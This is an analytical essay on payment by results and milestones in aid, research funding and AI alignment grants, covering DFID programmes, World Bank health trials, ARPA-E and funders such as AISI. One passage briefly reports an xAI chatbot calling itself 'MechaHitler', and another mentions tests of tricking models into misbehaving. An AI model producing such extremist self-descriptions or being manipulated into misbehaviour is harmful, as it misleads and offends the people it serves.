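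In Pakistan, DFID paid charities for the quantity of reproductive health services they provided in rural areas, measured by three indicators. The programme's own data were good, it was meeting its targets, and an independent mid-term review was positive. But when Sophie Witter and colleagues compared the programme's areas with control areas, Clist reports, the change since the start was about the same or worse on most indicators. DFID said it was surprised. If the use of a service is rising everywhere, a programme that counts only its own patients will appear to succeed. The evaluation covered the whole programme, so it shows that the payments were not enough to make the programme succeed, but not whether the payments themselves did any good or harm.

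The programme in northern Uganda came closer to a fair test. DFID paid 21 non-profit health facilities in the Acholi sub-region by results and gave ten in nearby Lango ordinary input funding. In *Final Impact Assessment of the Results-Based Financing Programme for Northern Uganda*, Valadez, Jeffery and colleagues (2015) gave each sub-region points for improvement between 2012 and 2015. Acholi earned 50% of the available points and Lango 20%, which Clist describes as 2.5 times the performance of the traditional mechanism.

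| | Points available | Acholi (paid by results) | Lango (input funding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of care | 8 | 2.16 | 2.31 |
| Use of services | 5 | 3.83 | 0 |
| Affordability | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in illness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 9.49 | 3.81 |

Acholi's lead comes entirely from use and affordability. Quality of care improved slightly more in Lango, and Valadez and colleagues found consistently poor clinical care in the facilities paid by results. The share of households with a sick member also fell more in Lango. Some of Lango's zeros are also misleading. It earned nothing for access because its facilities already offered the main services for mothers and children and kept offering them, while Acholi earned half a point for catching up.

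The ratio of 2.5 also depends on how many points each heading carries. If the four headings counted equally, Acholi would score 43% and Lango 35%. Equal weighting would give a single question about illness a lot of influence, but the original weights are not obviously better. DFID did not assign the sub-regions at random, and it compared only one with one other, so any local event in those three years could explain the difference. Children's use of the Acholi facilities still rose substantially, and this is probably the most encouraging evidence from a DFID programme about the effect of the payment itself.

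### What the reviews found

Dijkstra narrowed 867 search results to 48 sources, 29 of them about health. She concludes that the evidence of effectiveness is mixed, especially once she accounts for study quality. One of her sources, a review by Ogundeji and colleagues, covered 96 studies from rich and poor countries. About 70% of the results measured in these studies showed a positive effect, but a very small one. Studies with weaker designs were 24 times as likely as randomized trials to find a positive effect. That figure almost certainly refers to odds, since it comes from a logistic regression. If half of the randomized trials found a positive effect, about 96% of the weaker studies would.

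The most careful review of health schemes in poor and middle-income countries is *Paying for performance to improve the delivery of health interventions*, by Diaconu, Falconer and colleagues (2021). They wrote it for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, and included 59 studies published up to 2018, 49 of which compared paying for performance with business as usual. Paying for performance probably made health workers, medicines and working equipment more available, but its effects on the use of services were mixed. It may have slightly improved the health outcomes it targeted, though results varied between studies. One study found that newborn deaths fell by up to 22% in participating clinics, while another found that they rose by about 6.5% in the areas the paid clinics served.

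Diaconu and colleagues rate most of this evidence as low certainty, which in their grading means the true effect is quite likely to differ from the estimate by enough to change a decision. Only one of the 59 studies assessed results-based aid, so the review provides little evidence about contracts like DFID's with Ethiopia and Rwanda.

Seventeen studies compared paying for performance with another approach, usually a similar amount of money not tied to performance. In these comparisons, paying for performance may have made little or no difference to health. It may have improved the quality of antenatal care and family planning, and led women to seek antenatal care earlier, but fewer may have used care after the birth. Wealthier people may have gained more from some of the services that earned payments. None of these studies reported on whether the payments distorted other work. The Indonesian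 village trial, which gave both groups the same grants and looked widely for neglect, is one of the best sources on that question.

Dijkstra's review leaves out impact bonds, which are particularly hard to test in this way. The enrolment figure for the Educate Girls bond in India measures enrolment against a target, which may have been too easy or too hard. Comparing the charity's villages with villages it did not serve would test its teaching and recruitment. To learn whether the bond helped, an evaluator would also need villages where Educate Girls did the same work under an ordinary grant. Testing an outcomes fund, which pools donors' money to pay for results under many such contracts, would also require a comparison with ordinary grants.

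### Performance pay against unconditional funding

The largest comparison of this kind comes from the World Bank, which had a reason to hope for favorable results because its fund for poor countries had put $2.4 billion into performance-based health projects. *Improving Effective Coverage in Health*, a 2022 report by De Walque, Kandpal and colleagues, pooled data from Cameroon, Nigeria, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Some clinics got performance pay, while others got money without conditions. In Nigeria, a facility on performance pay might earn $12 for each birth, $1.20 for an antenatal visit and $0.80 for a fully immunized child. Both groups could decide how to spend their money and got more supervision and community involvement than before.

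Cameroon's trial separated these elements most clearly by dividing facilities into four groups. The first got performance pay, the second got extra money that did not depend on performance, the third got only extra supervision, and the fourth got nothing new.

Across the five countries, performance pay and unconditional funding for clinics both often improved on business as usual. But performance pay had no detectable advantage over unconditional funding, except that more women gave birth in a health facility. This was true even where the unconditional funding was significantly smaller than the whole performance package. Unconditional funding also avoids the cost of verifying results, which in one estimate was as much as a third of administrative costs. Performance pay programs can reduce this cost by checking mainly the facilities most likely to misreport.

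These estimates could have missed a small advantage, and a higher share of births in clinics is worthwhile. The finding also comes from health systems where clinics often had no operating budget, so any money they controlled was likely to help. De Walque and colleagues think performance pay may make more sense in countries where clinics already have budgets, autonomy and good management.

Their data also suggest why the condition added so little. In five African countries, health workers carried out only about 50% to 60% of the steps the World Health Organization considers essential in antenatal care. A worker may miss a step because the clinic has no test kit, because they never learned to do the test, or because they have the kit and the knowledge but don't do it. Only the last reason is mainly a matter of effort, and it accounted for up to a third of the shortfall. If workers complete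 55% of the steps, perfect effort would raise the figure to at most 70%, and closing the rest of the gap would require supplies and training.

In Cameroon and Nigeria, the performance schemes improved equipment and supplies more than they improved care. In some cases, workers left out more of the steps they were able to perform. This may be because they received the equipment for steps they had previously been unable to perform, but still left them out. For example, a nurse might have received a kit for testing a pregnant woman's blood and still not tested. In Kyrgyzstan, training with anatomical models improved clinical care in a group of facilities that got no performance pay.

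Performance pay does not seem to reliably increase health workers' motivation. *The effect of performance based financing interventions on health worker motivation* (2025) compares performance pay with business as usual in six national pilots. Overall motivation rose in Nigeria and Kyrgyzstan but not in Cameroon, Tajikistan, Zambia or Zimbabwe. The result for Zambia conflicts with the earlier evaluation that found large gains there.

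Performance pay may work partly by telling staff what matters. De Walque and colleagues interpret the evidence from Argentina and Nigeria this way, and Clist's 2017 review of DFID's programmes found fairly convincing evidence that recipients paid more attention to the results in their contracts, sometimes even when the sums were small. If so, publishing a few priorities might achieve much of the same effect without paying for each result. Such payments can also draw attention to the wrong thing. De Walque and colleagues found health workers giving pregnant women tetanus injections without checking whether the women had already had one, and a clinic paid for each injection has even less reason to check.

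Donors can also pay patients. A meta-analysis that De Walque and colleagues describe compared performance schemes with vouchers for care and with cash transfers to families that use certain services. Average effects were mostly between 2 and 7 percentage points and were similar for all three approaches, except that cash transfers increased antenatal visits more. The better choice probably depends on what keeps patients from getting care, since bonuses for nurses will not help patients who cannot afford the bus fare, nor will cash help a family with no clinic to go to.

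### Small and big schemes

Clist argues that two designs make sense. A "small" scheme adds a modest payment to an already well-designed project to draw attention to a known bottleneck. A "big" scheme relies on the payment to change how the recipient works, as cash on delivery was meant to do.

| | Small scheme | Big scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Weak | Strong |
| Measure | Fair and very simple; can be an output | Excellent; an outcome, and can be complex |
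| Verification | Must be cheap | Can be expensive |
| Contract | Can be short | Long, with repeated payments on one measure |
| Recipient's freedom | Ordinary controls do less harm | Little tracking of inputs; plans easy to change |
| Ability to withhold money | Less important | Essential |

The features in each column depend on one another. Suppose a donor spends £1 million on clinics and makes £50,000 of it depend on the number of births there. If the extra attention this brings is worth £20,000, a £5,000 check of the registers leaves a gain of £15,000. A £60,000 household survey would instead leave a loss of £40,000. The same survey would be a minor expense in a scheme that paid £10 million a year for results.

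Complexity is also justified only when the payment is large. Clist found that governments, charities and individual health workers often did not bother to understand a complicated tariff when it offered little money. DFID's contract with Ethiopia was complicated, with 44 baselines, but provided only a small incentive.

Clist places the Nepalese fund, some of the Ugandan projects and some of the World Bank's health schemes in the small category, and considers the evidence for such schemes mixed. Their success depends so much on the rest of the project that it is hard to attribute it to the payment. He also concludes that schemes fitting neither design do worse than traditional aid. His reasoning is persuasive, but few of his eight cases included a comparison with traditional aid, so the conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

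None of the eight was truly big, because DFID never combined a strong incentive and an excellent measure with a long contract and real freedom for the recipient. Advocates can therefore say, with some justification, that nobody has tested the idea. Theory predicts that weak, short contracts will achieve little, so disappointing results from them are weak evidence against strong, long ones. The strongest evidence of lasting effects in the World Bank's health schemes comes from the Argentine province of Misiones, where the payment for certain services tripled.

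Clist accepts that the contracts differed from the ideal but considers it naive to say only that. Donors struggle to withhold money, delegate decisions and keep long-term promises, whatever kind of aid they give. A donor that could overcome these problems could also give better grants. If payment by results works only for such a donor, it doesn't solve the problem that made it attractive.

Both arguments can be right, because the advocates describe what a big scheme would achieve if a donor carried it out, while Clist addresses whether a donor that announces one will carry it out. Clist's argument matters more for an agency choosing how to spend next year's budget. Even DFID, an enthusiastic donor, did not produce one big scheme among the eight. The new American health awards may provide stronger incentives, but their results will be hard to interpret unless someone compares them with similar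 programmes under ordinary funding.

### Where the method does best

Donors have often used *output-based aid* for the energy and water companies that Dijkstra considers the most promising recipients. The subsidy covers the gap between the full cost of a service and what a poor customer can pay. Suppose it costs a company $200 to connect a house to the water main, and the family can afford $120. The company will not connect the house without help, so a donor offers $80 for each poor household, payable once an inspector has seen water come out of the tap.

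This contract avoids many of the problems that DFID's education pilots had. The company can complete the connection in days and controls nearly all of the work. The inspector can see the result, which is close to what the donor wants. The company would otherwise have no reason to serve families who cannot pay the full price, so the payment is likely to change what it does. Since the company can raise money from lenders or shareholders, the donor may get more built than its own budget would pay for.

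The donor still wastes its $80 if the family would have found the full $200 anyway. The company may also connect the houses nearest the main and leave out poorer ones further away, or use cheap pipes that fail after the inspector has left. A donor could pay more for distant houses and hold back part of the subsidy until the water has run for a year, but the contract would then be more expensive to check and the company would wait longer for its money.

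The argument for these schemes is stronger than the evidence. Of Dijkstra's 48 sources, one deals only with water and two only with energy, though some broader ones also cover these sectors. Companies do not usually receive ordinary aid for such work, so it is hard to find a comparison group that received the same money without the condition. Dijkstra notes that researchers often do not know whether the schemes had unintended effects or cost less than the alternatives.

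She finds that schemes in other sectors tend to work better when the people affected help design them, recipients consider the indicators fair, the donor can adjust the indicators, and someone independent verifies the results. Technical assistance alongside the payments often helped too. But the Kyrgyz trial found that advice and training can improve a clinic's work without payment for results, so schemes that include them may owe some of their success to the assistance rather than the incentive.

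## Milestones and output counts in research funding

Research teams often don't know which method will work, and it may take years to tell whether their results are valuable. This makes research harder to pay for by results than connecting houses to a water main, which a company knows how to do and an inspector can check within days. Funders still want to check on progress, so many set milestones, which are stages or deliverables that a team agrees to complete by certain dates. Others count publications. Both practices can steer researchers towards work that is likely to succeed, but an American energy agency has used milestones to manage risky projects with fairly good results.

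### A known method or a new one

In the principal-agent model, the recipient knows how to do the work and the funder only has to get them to do it. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) adds a choice of method. A researcher works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period they can idle, use a known method, or try a new one whose chance of success is uncertain. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, it then looks better than the known one. The funder sees the successes and failures but not which method the researcher used.

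Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method works either every time or never, and there is a 35% chance that it works. A team that uses the known method for two years can expect one success. A team that tries the new method first, and goes back to the known one if it fails, can expect

0.35 + 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.5) = 1.025

The first 0.35 is the chance of success in year one. The other two terms are for year two, when the team repeats the new method if it worked or returns to the known one if it didn't. Trying the new method is slightly better, although it will probably fail in the first year. Over ten years the advantage grows to about 6.4 successes against 5, because the team can use what it learned for longer.

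Whether the team takes the risk depends on how the funder pays. The table shows the team's average income over two years.

| Payment terms | Known method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| £100,000 per success, both years guaranteed | £100,000 | £102,500 |
| £100,000 per success, but the contract ends after a first-year failure | £75,000 | £70,000 |
| £200,000 for a first-year success only | £100,000 | £70,000 |
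| £200,000 for a second-year success only | £100,000 | £135,000 |

Ordinary payment per result barely favours the new method, so a team that found it slightly more trouble would not try it. If the funder stops after an early failure, or pays only for early success, the team does better with the known method. Only payment for late success gives the team a strong reason to try the new method.

However, under those terms a team could idle in the first year, use the known method in the second and still earn £100,000 on average. The funder should therefore pay more for two successes than for a failure followed by a success. If a year's work costs the team £50,000 and an idle team never succeeds, Manso's formulas give the cheapest contract that makes the new method worth trying. It pays about £193,000 for two successes, £100,000 for a failure followed by a success, and nothing for a success followed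 by a failure. On average, a team that tries the new method breaks even, while one that uses the known method in both years loses about £27,000.

Manso shows that a funder may do best to pay for early failure when the new method is more radical than the one in this example. An early failure can then be better evidence than two successes that the team took the risk. Here, two successes are the better evidence, because trying the new method first makes them 1.4 times as likely (35% against 25%) and a first-year failure only 1.3 times as likely (65% against 50%).

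The funder also has to commit in advance. A series of one-year contracts cannot replace that commitment, because rewarding first-year success encourages the team to use the known method, and rewarding first-year failure encourages it to idle. The threat of ending the contract discourages both idling and exploration, so its effect depends on whether idling or sticking to the known method is the bigger danger. Quick feedback is essential, because a team cannot abandon a new method if it doesn't know the method has failed. But for routine work, Manso finds that short contracts and ordinary performance pay are enough.

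Most of the reward in the model still depends on eventual success, so the model does not support funding without conditions. It also assumes that the funder knows the odds well enough to set the payments, which is hard in a new field.

### Hughes investigators and government grantees

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) looked for the same pattern among biomedical scientists. They compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, with scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. An NIH grant typically paid for a defined project for three to five years, and a scientist with poor results was unlikely to get it renewed. Hughes appointed people for five years and let them change direction. Its first review was lenient, and scientists whose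 appointments were not renewed received two years of declining support.

Azoulay and his co-authors tracked the work of 73 scientists, appointed by Hughes between 1993 and 1995, through 2006. They compared how these scientists' output changed after the appointments with the change among scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers, giving more weight to those whose earlier records resembled the Hughes investigators'. They estimated that a Hughes appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% of papers by 96%. The investigators also moved into newer lines of research.

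They also had more flops, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. But they published 39% more papers altogether, so the share of flops hardly changed, while the share of highly cited papers rose by about 40%. The flops are often taken as a sign that they took more risks, but the change in their research topics is probably better evidence of exploration.

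Hughes did not choose its investigators at random. Its reviewers may have seen promise that earlier publications did not show, and weighting by past record cannot correct for that. An appointment also brought prestige, advice from leading scientists and often more money. The results fit Manso's model well, but they don't isolate the effect of tolerating failure, and they cover only a small number of elite individual scientists who had already proved themselves.

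### Money and promotion for publications

In the 1990s, the Australian government began to distribute part of universities' research money by a formula that counted publications with little regard to quality. Linda Butler found in *Explaining Australia's Increased Share of ISI Publications* (2003) that the country's share of papers in a major citation index had risen by 25% in a decade. Over the same period, the citation impact of its papers fell from sixth among 11 rich countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Butler blamed the use of publication counts, which many universities had also adopted in their internal budgets.

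Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström reanalysed the case in *Perverse Effects of Output-Based Research Funding?* (2017). Using a longer run of data, they found that after Australia adopted the formula, the country's output and citation impact both rose, and they concluded that any effect on quality was positive. Butler replied that they had misunderstood the Australian context.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Publication counts entered the national formula only in the first half of the 1990s, and research takes years to produce papers and citations, so the formula could hardly have caused a decline that was complete by 1993, though local counting within universities might have. The later improvement could equally have come from other changes, such as more collaboration with foreign scientists. Counting publications probably led Australian researchers to publish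 more, but its effect on quality remains unclear.

Giving more weight to articles in leading journals may help. Norway's formula, introduced in the mid-2000s, gave them three times as many points as articles in ordinary journals. Jesper Schneider, Kaare Aagaard and Carter Bloch compared the two countries in *What Happens When National Research Funding Is Linked to Differentiated Publication Counts?* (2016) and found that Norwegian output rose while its citation impact stayed stable.

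Citations can be gamed too. After Italy reformed its universities in 2010, candidates for professorships in many fields had to pass thresholds based on publications and citations. The reward was promotion rather than a grant, but scientists had a similar reason to raise their counts. Marco Seeber and colleagues studied 886 Italian scientists in *Self-Citations as Strategic Response to the Use of Metrics for Career Decisions* (2019). Self-citation increased strongly among junior academics and scientists with relatively few citations, who had the most to gain. A general change in citation habits would not easily explain the larger increase in these groups.

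Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich found in *Citation Gaming Induced by Bibliometric Evaluation* (2019) that the share of citations to Italian papers that came from Italy rose after the reform and became the highest among the large research countries they compared. They suspect that some scientists had formed clubs to cite each other. This measure also includes honest citations between Italian colleagues, so it is weaker evidence of gaming than the study of individuals. A committee could exclude self-citations from the count, but it would have trouble distinguishing a citation club from a group of people who work on the same problem.

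### Active management at ARPA-E

The strongest case for milestones in research comes from ARPA-E, an agency that the US Congress created in 2007 to support energy technologies too risky for industry. Congress modelled it on the defence agency DARPA. The law requires ARPA-E to assess its programmes through technical milestones.

Programme directors, who are usually scientists or engineers on three-year terms, design programmes around measurable goals. One programme in 2010 looked for ways to store electricity at a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. The director recommends projects for funding and agrees milestones with each team before work begins. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) examined what happened next, using records from the agency's first six years. The average award was $2.3 million, and projects initially ran for six months to four years.

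Each ARPA-E team reports every quarter and meets the director, who rates its progress green, yellow or red. *GOPHURRS Technical Project Management Aspects* (2024), the agency's presentation for new grantees, describes a yellow milestone as incomplete but still likely to be met, and a red one as far behind schedule or well short of its target. Teams assess themselves first, but they have to show data, and the agency does not always agree.

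When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why. If the target was too ambitious, the director and the team may agree to lower, postpone or drop it. If the team met its targets easily, the director may make later ones harder. According to the National Academies, at least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any kind of change was probably higher, because the database did not separately record revised targets or dates.

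The agency seldom stops a project. Of 440 completed projects, it ended 25 early, or about 6%, and 22 of those were rated red at the end. But 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, and a project rated red had about a one in three chance of a better rating the next quarter. If the agency had automatically ended every project after two red quarters in a row, it might have stopped roughly 25% of the projects, including some that recovered and ran to completion.

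ARPA-E's approach is closer to Manso's contract for exploration than it may look, since teams get quick feedback and an early failure is rarely fatal. But the teams have much less freedom than Hughes investigators. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) argue that at such agencies the programme director does much of the exploration, because he or she can fund several competing approaches and expect some to fail.

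Directors appear to take risks. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) found that directors chose about half of ARPA-E's projects despite low scores from outside reviewers. They were also more likely to choose a proposal if the reviewers disagreed about it. On short-term measures, the low-scoring projects did as well on average as the others.

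A funder that can stop failing projects can take on riskier ones. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that staff often changed projects' budgets and timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects they shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term results than other projects of similar final size. Staff may have correctly identified the weaker projects, but losing money partway through could also have damaged some of them.

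ARPA-E's overall record is encouraging. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) summarizes a second National Academies evaluation, in which companies with ARPA-E awards later obtained more patents and follow-on funding than rejected applicants. Grist reports that the agency's $4 billion had led to more than $20 billion in additional funding and over 1,400 patents.

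These figures do not show how much the milestones contributed. Directors try to pick the most promising applicants, who might have done better anyway, and an award also brings money, advice and credibility with investors. Nobody seems to have compared similar ARPA-E projects with and without active management. The 2017 committee noted that researchers would need a control group and a record of why each milestone changed even to learn how those changes affect a project's ratings.

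ARPA-E's habits could also reflect aid donors' reluctance to withhold money. On average, the agency added $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its schedule, which could mean that directors were giving promising teams more time or that they were unwilling to stop failing ones. But staff reacted to bad results, and projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to be ended, so leniency is unlikely to be the whole explanation. ARPA-E provides good evidence that a funder can hold teams to milestones while supporting risky research, and some evidence that doing so helps.

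### Fixed and revisable milestones

An ARPA-E milestone works differently from one that triggers payment under a results contract. Suppose a team agrees to build a battery that survives 1,000 charges within a year. After six months it finds that its material fails at 400, but another might reach 5,000 with two more years of work. If the contract pays £500,000 only if the battery meets the target on time, the team has to patch up the first battery or lose the money. A director who can revise the milestone could let the team switch materials and set a new test for the next quarter, or could decide that neither material is worth pursuing and end the project.

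With a *fixed milestone*, the funder decides in advance what counts as success and pays when the team achieves it. This is payment by results, and it works best when both sides already know what the work should produce. It also protects the team from a funder who changes its mind. With a *revisable milestone*, the funder and the team use the target to check whether the project is on course, and a missed target leads to a decision about what to do next. The team still has a reason to perform because it could lose its funding, but this depends more on the director's judgement than on a set price for each result.

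That judgement is expensive. In 2017 ARPA-E had about 15 programme directors, supported by technical contractors, for a budget of roughly $280 million a year. A funder without such people can still revise milestones, but it may not be able to tell a sensible change of plan from an excuse. Revising milestones can also weaken incentives. A team that expects to renegotiate may promise too much to win the award, and a team that expects harder targets after doing well may hold back some of its progress.

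DARPA has moved between the two approaches. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues recount that it mostly bet on good people in the 1960s and 1990s. From 2001 to 2008 it more often set milestones and ended projects that missed them. University researchers' share of its funding fell by half in that period, but the agency was also turning towards applied military work, so the milestones may not have been the main cause.

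Even when milestones can be revised, funders need some way to measure progress. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the ARPA model suits technologies that are new but already exist, where a funder can set numerical goals and track progress towards them. They doubt that it would suit an effort to understand the human brain, because nobody has a practical way to measure that understanding.

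## Milestone funding of AI alignment organizations

AI alignment researchers study how to build and deploy AI systems that do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control as they become more capable. Nobody has a practical way to measure progress in much of this work, the same problem that Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues saw in brain research. Several funders of alignment research still ask for milestones, but they tie money to them less tightly than aid donors do under payment by results.

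### What funders require

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025, offering universities and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to AISI's *Grants*, it pays each team monthly for work already done, once the team submits "milestone-based reporting". In exceptional cases it may make one payment in advance. Teams also attend regular progress meetings.

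AISI runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project, for a coalition of 16 governments, companies and philanthropies that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund likewise pays monthly against a milestone report, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, and covers all of a project's eligible costs, according to *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*.

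Under these terms, a team earns its money by doing the agreed work and reporting on it. A team that tests a method, finds that it fails and says so can still recover its costs. The team does face the threat that AISI might stop the grant, since its example contract provides for a monthly review. By Clist and Verschoor's tests, this is an audited contract because the funder is paying for activity it can observe.

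The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, puts somewhat more at stake. Its grants usually range from $10,000 to over $300,000. According to its *Secure AI Grant*, it may pay for longer or larger projects in instalments, with later instalments depending on progress. Grantees send it brief updates on agreed milestones. A team that falls behind could lose the money for its next stage, but would normally already have the money for the current one.

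The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, controls grantees through the work plan. Under ARIA's *Standard Grant Agreement*, a grantee can spend the money only on agreed activities and needs ARIA's written consent to change them. ARIA has also funded alignment research in stages through its Safeguarded AI programme. It first paid a handful of teams to develop full proposals. It then invited bids for a single £18 million grant to host an entire research agenda, as ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* describes. Teams without a first-stage grant could also bid, so an early grant improved a team's chances but did not guarantee further funding.

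Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, offers something closer to core funding. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The grants could fund a single project, support an existing research organization as a whole, or start a new one. Applicants had to pass legal checks before payment, but the call's description of the application process does not mention payment on research milestones. An organization that depends on such grants has to persuade a funder again when the money runs out, which puts pressure on it to perform.

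Regranting passes this decision to individuals. Manifund, a funding platform, gives budgets to people who know the field, called regrantors, and lets them choose whom to support. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,000 per grant. Regrantors can give in small steps. For example, Joel Becker made four grants totaling $72,000 between July and December 2025 to AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI. Nothing suggests that the later grants depended on agreed milestones, but Becker could see what the group had done before giving more.

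Prizes are closer to payment for results, because entrants do the work first and only the winners get paid. But judges often choose the best entries instead of checking each against a fixed standard, so a team cannot know in advance how good its work needs to be. Entrants also bear a lot of risk. If ten teams each spend £20,000 competing for one prize of £100,000, nine lose what they spent, and all ten together spend twice what the funder pays.

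| Terms | Example | What releases the money | What a failed experiment can cost the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost repayment against a report | AISI | A report on work the team has done | Future months, if the funder stops the grant |
| Tranches | Foresight Institute | Progress in the previous stage | Later instalments |
| Renewal | Open Philanthropy | The funder's decision on a new grant | The next grant |
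| Payment for a verified result | None of the funders above | A check that the team achieved the result | Money the team has already spent |

Only payment for a verified result fully matches the payment-by-results contracts used in aid. The comparison with aid is therefore more useful as a warning about terms alignment funders might adopt than as a description of their current terms. Cost repayment and tranches could still cause milder versions of the same problems, because a team that wants its grant to continue has a reason to look good on whatever the funder reviews.

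### What a milestone can measure

A funder can easily check whether an alignment team has delivered a promised paper, software tool or score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). It cannot check how much the work has reduced the risk from future AI systems, because those systems do not exist yet. The funder could ask experts to judge this, but the usefulness of their judgments depends largely on whether they agree.

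The best evidence on whether AI safety researchers agree about which research proposals are better is that they do so only when the choice is fairly clear. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published by Anthropic in August, had ten AI safety researchers score 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair.

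Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among judgements where the researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that human researchers agree 77% of the time.

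These percentages can be turned into a rough estimate of how reliable a single judge is. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two judges each pick it with probability *p*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 77% then implies that each judge is right about 87% of the time, and an agreement of 53% implies about 62%.

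Suppose a funder holds back £90,000 for a milestone, and a reviewer passes good work with probability *p* and poor work with probability 1 − *p*. Doing good work instead of poor work raises the team's expected payment by (2*p* − 1) × £90,000.

| Judgements compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one judge | Expected reward for good work over poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% | £22,000 |
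| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 80% | £54,000 |
| The 92 selected pairs | 77% | 87% | £66,000 |

With the least reliable reviewers, the team risks losing £90,000 but gains only £22,000 on average from doing the work well. Funders would probably be more reliable than that, because the researchers had little time (about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, by one *TASTE* reader's estimate) and were judging plans, which give a reviewer less to go on than finished work. But the 77% figure is too optimistic for milestone reviews, because a funder also has to decide the unclear cases.

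More time would resolve only some of the disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize or how future AI systems would behave, and another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Even if an experiment showed whether a technique worked on today's models, two reviewers could still disagree about whether the result matters.

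AI reviewers would be much cheaper, and a funder could use them to check every monthly report, but they are not yet reliable enough at this kind of judgement. The best of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points and small differences between models mean little.

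The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points. The sample was small, but an AI reviewer with the same bias might pass a report that fits the wording of a milestone and mark down a team that found something more important.

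Funders that cannot rely on their judgement of research quality will be tempted to use countable measures instead. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) used the speed at which a paper gathers citations as a proxy for good research, though they suspected the proxy was flawed. An alignment team paid by this measure would benefit from choosing fashionable topics, and could split one result into several papers that cite each other.

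Benchmark scores can rise without any work by the funded team, as AI models become more capable in general. Suppose a team will be paid if it raises a model's score on a test of honest answers from 80% to 90%. Six months later, a company releases a stronger model that scores 88% without the team's help. If the contract lets the team switch models, it needs only two more points, and the funder pays mostly for the company's progress. DFID made a similar mistake in Ethiopia when it paid for exam numbers that were rising as the year group grew.

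But alignment funders have a remedy that DFID lacked. They can ask the team to apply its technique to one copy of a model, leave another copy alone and compare the two. The comparison shows what the technique did to that model, but not whether it will work on a more capable one. It also doesn't help with research that has no technique to test, such as an argument about which risks deserve attention.

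### Work that is hard to put in a milestone

Wei Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) distinguishes legible safety problems, which company leaders and policymakers can readily understand, from illegible ones, which are obscure or fall into a common blind spot. Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they understand remains open, so solving that problem may bring the release forward and leave less time for the problems they have overlooked. Dai also expects researchers and funders to neglect illegible problems, because they too have trouble seeing them.

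Several readers objected to the first part of this argument, doubting that leaders would wait for even the obvious problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Dai also describes a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that work on a legible problem may build the skills needed for a less legible one. These objections concern whether legible work does harm and do not affect the claim that funders neglect what they cannot understand.

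A milestone makes this neglect worse if the funder has to define success in advance. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai gives the example of AI philosophical competence, roughly how well AI systems can reason about philosophical questions. A team could promise a paper on it in nine months, but neither the team nor the funder could specify what the paper would have to establish. The team could more easily promise a 20% improvement on a standard test of whether users can trick a model into misbehaving.

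Work can also be neglected without milestones. Coefficient Giving's call contained no such test, yet it set a higher bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, even though it warned that every approach under discussion might fail for such systems. It also acknowledged that its 21 research areas were biased towards those its evaluators knew. Surveys of the whole field have the same problem. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* aims to include early and obscure work but, by its own account, captures mostly "legible work on legible problems".

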